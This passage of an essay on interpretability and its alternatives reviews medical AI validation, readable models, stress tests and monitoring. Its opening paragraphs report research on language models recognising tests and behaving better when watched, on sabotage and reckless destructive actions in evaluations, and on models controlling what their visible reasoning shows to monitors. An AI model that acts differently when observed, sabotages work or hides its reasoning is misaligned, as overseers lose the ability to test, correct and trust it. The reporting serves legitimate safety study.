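In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the intervention raised misaligned actions from none to one or a few. In scenarios about financial crime, where the model mentioned tests only 10% of the time, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic concludes that awareness of tests explains part of the good behaviour and that the model had also improved for other reasons. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved about 11% of the time on the workplace scenarios without intervention. A sample of 100 prompts is too small to distinguish that rate from 8%, but the older model's rate on the sabotage scenarios was clearly higher, at above 40%.

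The researchers also looked for the effect without changing the model. They took 1,000 responses from an earlier stage of training and examined those that did not mention a test. Four autoencoder units predicted which of these were misaligned only slightly better than chance. This supports the view that the internal signal has some influence on ordinary behaviour, but suggests that it accounts for a small part of the variation.

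In this case, reading the model's internals exposed a mismatch that the test score did not show, but the people involved already had a strong reason to look for it because the model had been writing down its suspicions that it was being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that awareness of tests partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised them as tests. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that it did not trust the results to represent real extreme situations.

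The problem persists in newer models. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, and adds that the model does not always express them in words. The company also infers from evidence in the model's internals that when Mythos 5 takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, it is aware that they are transgressive. Editing the prompt cannot answer questions of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues' negative result is a reason for caution, because reading tools failed on easier questions where their output could be checked.

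Reading what a model writes, an alternative to interpretability, is also becoming less dependable. Monitors, which are often language models themselves, read another model's actions and written reasoning to stop harmful steps. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. According to UK AISI, other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

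## Other ways to deal with incomplete objectives and changed conditions

A developer can find out how changing a prompt affects a language model by running the new prompt, without any tool for reading the model's internals. Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that other problems behind the demand for interpretability may also have direct solutions.

### Interpretability as a means to an end

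Krishnan objects that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so researchers cannot tell whether a technical property, such as using few inputs, makes a model interpretable. She also points out that people often want interpretability as a means to another end, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. Someone who says a model has a "black box problem" assumes that the solution is to look inside the box, and may overlook other solutions.

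Suppose a lender's model refuses 10% of men and 20% of women with similar incomes and repayment histories. The lender can discover this by comparing refusal rates, and has reason to stop using the model before anyone knows how it works. Even an account of the model's workings might not settle whether the refusals are justified. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021), a summary of Krishnan's paper, quotes her comparison of such an account to a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing.

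Krishnan's advice works well when people can name their goal and measure it. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, reply that interpretability may be a useful all-purpose means, like money in daily life. The comparison fits a hospital that does not know what might be wrong with its model and so cannot choose a specific test. It fits less well once the hospital knows what it is looking for, because different tasks need different explanations, whereas the same money buys most things. According to Pedeferri, Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

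### Judging a model like a drug

In medicine, some writers want to judge a model as regulators judge a drug, by what happens to patients. Grote calls this position reliabilism and traces it to the philosopher Alex John London, who set it out in 2019. London argues that medical knowledge of causes is often too incomplete to support good explanations, so hospitals should rely on careful testing, preferably in randomised trials. Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain. On this view, the pneumonia network correctly predicted deaths under usual care, and the mistake would have been to use it for a decision that nobody had tested.

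Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion about decisions for individual patients. They consider current explanation methods unlikely to reduce bias or justify trust in such decisions, and recommend thorough validation on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere. They also caution against requiring explainability for clinical use.

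A version of reliabilism that does not depend on trials alone comes from Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*. They argue that a program which explains a model may be as opaque as the model, so a doctor who trusts a heat map needs a reason to trust the program that drew it. This is a good objection to post hoc explanations but has less force against a model that people can read directly. Durán and Jongsma look for other grounds for trust:

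- comparisons with known solutions and experimental data
- checks on whether a result is an artefact of the way the model was built
- a record of the system's past successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

They would add transparency to this list but are unclear about how much it matters. They write in one place that trust in a model does not require transparency, and in another that transparency is necessary but not sufficient.

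Durán and Jongsma also distinguish between believing a model's output and acting on it. A model might reliably predict that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. For the sake of safety, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Testing can establish that the prediction is reliable, but the model's objective does not specify how to weigh the risk of infection against the side effects, so doctors still have to decide that themselves.

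### A trial with 106,000 women

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that is a good example of what reliabilists ask for. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

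The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The result meets this standard but does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Radiologists found 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (the specificity).

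The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier analysis of the trial's first 80,033 participants, in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. Finding more cancers is only a proxy for helping patients, because some of those cancers might never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better measure because screening should ideally have caught them, but they are still a proxy for deaths and illness. A trial can therefore have an incomplete objective too, though its organisers can choose an outcome much closer to what patients care about than a training loss is.

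Grote's main objection to London is that a model's performance transfers less reliably than a drug's effect. If a drug trial includes patients from all the relevant groups, doctors often assume that the drug will have a similar effect elsewhere, although philosophers dispute how safe this assumption is. But a model can fail even at another hospital in the same city. Grote gives the example of a program for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the images taken at a hospital in Thailand, because the lighting was poor.

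Software also changes, whereas a drug's composition usually stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in the Swedish trial with a newer one. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. The versions hardly differed on interval cancers. In the trial, two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest score and one read the rest, so a hospital that installs the newer version no longer follows exactly the procedure that the trial tested. The change looks like an improvement, but repeating the full trial for every update would take years.

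Grote also worries that reliabilism leaves doctors little to do except defer to the model, and that good average performance may not mean much for a particular patient. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) likewise argues that clinical validation alone cannot prevent a loss of human control. These objections show that a trial is not enough, but not that an explanation would provide what the trial lacks. Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places.

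### Using only models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects both unreadable models and post hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. She argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would be the same as the model and could replace it. An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misdescribe how it works. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a secret scoring system that American courts use to predict reoffending, with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race, since age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

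Rudin's alternative is to build models that people can read, and she denies that this usually costs accuracy when the inputs are meaningful measurements. One of her examples is a model that predicts a new arrest within two years if any of these rules applies:

- The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences.
- The person has more than three earlier offences.

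Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Longer forms also leave more room for typing errors. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the rules match a model that is secret, not one that is too complicated to understand. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, and that it would apparently be readable if the company published it. Better evidence comes from her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results led to larger gains, because the team could correct the data and its own false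 assumptions about them. The pneumonia model with readable curves supports her in the same way.

Readable models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel means little to a reader. Rudin thinks some kinds of readable models can work on images without losing accuracy, such as those that compare a case with earlier ones. Grote doubts that very simple models are feasible for much of medicine, where most recent advances have come from large neural networks, and prefers networks with some readable parts. Rudin concedes that readable models take more computation and expertise to build. She has never come across a high-stakes problem that required an unreadable model, but her experience is mainly in criminal justice, health records, energy and finance.

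To encourage developers to try, she suggests banning unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. A milder policy would require anyone who introduces an unreadable model to report how well readable ones perform. Neither policy would change the objective. The three rules above predict arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. A judge who reads these rules can see at once that they treat young men more harshly than young women and can ask whether that is fair, but has to know about policing to question the use of arrests.

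### Direct remedies for each gap

If developers know what an objective lacks, they can add it, as with patients' adherence in the cholesterol example, but the new objective covers only what they add. Suppose a lender requires its model to approve men and women at the same rate, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, half of each group under 40. The model could approve 300 younger and 300 older men, and 400 younger and 200 older women. The approval rate is 60% for both sexes, as the lender required, but only 40% for older women, compared with 80% for younger women and 60% for men of either age group.

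Worst-group training, the idea behind Group DRO, minimises the error on the group on which the model does worst, instead of the average error. For example, a hospital's patients might be 90% adults and 10% children.

| | Error for adults | Error for children | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 30% | 6.6% |
| Model B | 7% | 12% | 7.5% |

Ordinary training selects A, and worst-group training selects B. If B is used in a hospital where most patients are children, its error cannot rise above 12%, as long as the error within each group stays the same. Worst-group training protects against a change in the mix of patients, but not against a new scanner that raises the error in both groups.

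Collecting data from more hospitals can expose a model to more scanners, patients and treatment practices. To learn whether the model transfers, developers have to test it on hospitals left out of training, since a random split of the pooled images would let the model improve its score by recognising which hospital an image came from. They also need to test it at many hospitals, because success at ten chosen at random is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with failure at about a quarter of all hospitals. Data from more hospitals would not have corrected the asthma error if all of them gave asthmatics intensive care.

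In a stress test, developers deliberately change one condition, as when researchers swapped the markers on the Covid-19 X-rays. Developers can do this without access to the model's internals. Explanations can suggest what to change, as heat maps did in that case, though an experienced person may think of the same changes without them. A stress test can find a problem but does not fix it, and a model that passes may still fail under conditions that were not tested.

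A model can also abstain when an input looks unfamiliar and pass the case to a person. Developers typically score how far each input is from the training data and set a cutoff. If the cutoff makes the model refer 5% of ordinary cases, a hospital with 10,000 cases a year needs staff to review 500 of them, and many more if its images differ from the training data. The program in Thailand had this problem with the images it could not grade. Abstention does not help when an input looks familiar but its meaning has changed. A patient with asthma would look just like the asthmatics in the training data, so the asthma would not have caused the pneumonia network to abstain.

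### Monitoring after release

Staff can watch a model in use and correct it when its behaviour changes. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography software in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past cases from five screening services, the software found 54.1% of cancers, including those that came to light only later, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it at 12 London sites without letting it affect anyone's care.

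At the two services that ran these sites, the software flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further tests, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the software's cutoff for flagging a case. The rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, still above the human rate of 4.7% at both services. The software still ranked cases as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98, but the researchers had chosen the initial cutoff using data from 2016 and applied it to images from 2023. Newer equipment may have contributed, since in the older data the software had flagged 10.9% of women imaged on one recent type of scanner and 6.3% on its predecessor.

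Noticing and reducing this problem did not require an explanation of the software. But the flagging rate is available within days, while many missed cancers would come to light much later because British women wait three years between screenings. The London test included 9,266 cases and only 73 cancers found at screening, too few to detect a modest loss of accuracy. Kelly and colleagues also saw the mix of women attending change greatly from week to week, which makes a gradual decline hard to distinguish from chance. Monitoring can also falsely reassure staff when a model changes the outcomes it predicts. In the radiotherapy example, withholding treatment made the predictions look better.

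### Giving the system a narrower task

An organisation can also reduce the number of situations and goals that an objective has to cover. Suppose a clinic lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. The system then never has to weigh the benefits of a stronger drug, such as an acne pill, against its more serious side effects.

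The clinic could also loosen human review in stages. A physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then check a weekly sample. Suppose the system makes a certain mistake for one patient in 100, and the physician always recognises it. The chance that the mistake will not occur is 37% among the first 100 patients, but less than 1% among the first 500. If the mistake affects only one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that it will not occur before the weekly samples begin.

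The limits reduce the harm from errors more reliably than they help people notice them. If the system mistakes another skin disease for acne, the patient may get a mild but useless cream and a late diagnosis. The stages also depend on the number of patients, so if the first 500 arrive quickly, review could loosen before anyone knows how well the early patients responded.

### Faults that nobody thought to test for

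The remedies differ in how much they depend on someone suspecting a fault.

| Remedy | What people have to supply | Can it reveal a fault that nobody suspected? |
|---|---|---|
| Richer objective | The missing goal, in a form they can measure | No |
| Worst-group training | The groups, and a group label for each training case | No, though it may reduce a fault that affects a chosen group |
| Data from more sites | Outcomes from sites kept out of training | Yes, if the fault lowers the score there |
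| Stress tests | The condition to change | Only if the fault responds to that condition |
| Abstention | A measure of unfamiliarity and a cutoff | No, though it may avoid errors on unusual inputs |
| Monitoring | An outcome they can observe soon enough | Yes, if the fault changes that outcome noticeably |
| Narrower task | The limits of the task | No, though it limits the harm |
| Randomised trial | An outcome that matters to patients | Yes, if the fault harms enough participants |

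Krishnan and the reliabilists are therefore right that an organisation can discover an unsuspected fault without interpretability. A test at new hospitals showed that the Covid-19 networks were unsound before anyone knew which shortcuts they used. However, such a test needs data on outcomes, and a fault in a small group can disappear in the average. In the Swedish trial, each group had about 53,000 women and fewer than 100 interval cancers. If the software had tripled the rate of interval cancers among 1% of the women, it would have added about two cases, too few to distinguish from chance.

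People could find a fault of this size in a readable model before any patient is at risk, if the affected group has its own rule or curve, as asthmatics did. The mammography software has no rule or curve to inspect, and heat maps have a poor record of revealing faults that their readers do not already suspect. Explanations can also help after an alarm. Kelly and colleagues reduced the flagging rate by moving a cutoff, which is a reasonable repair if the scores have merely shifted upwards. But if the software had begun to respond to some irrelevant feature of newer scanners, moving the cutoff could hide the problem and cause the software to miss cancers, so it would help to know why the scores rose.
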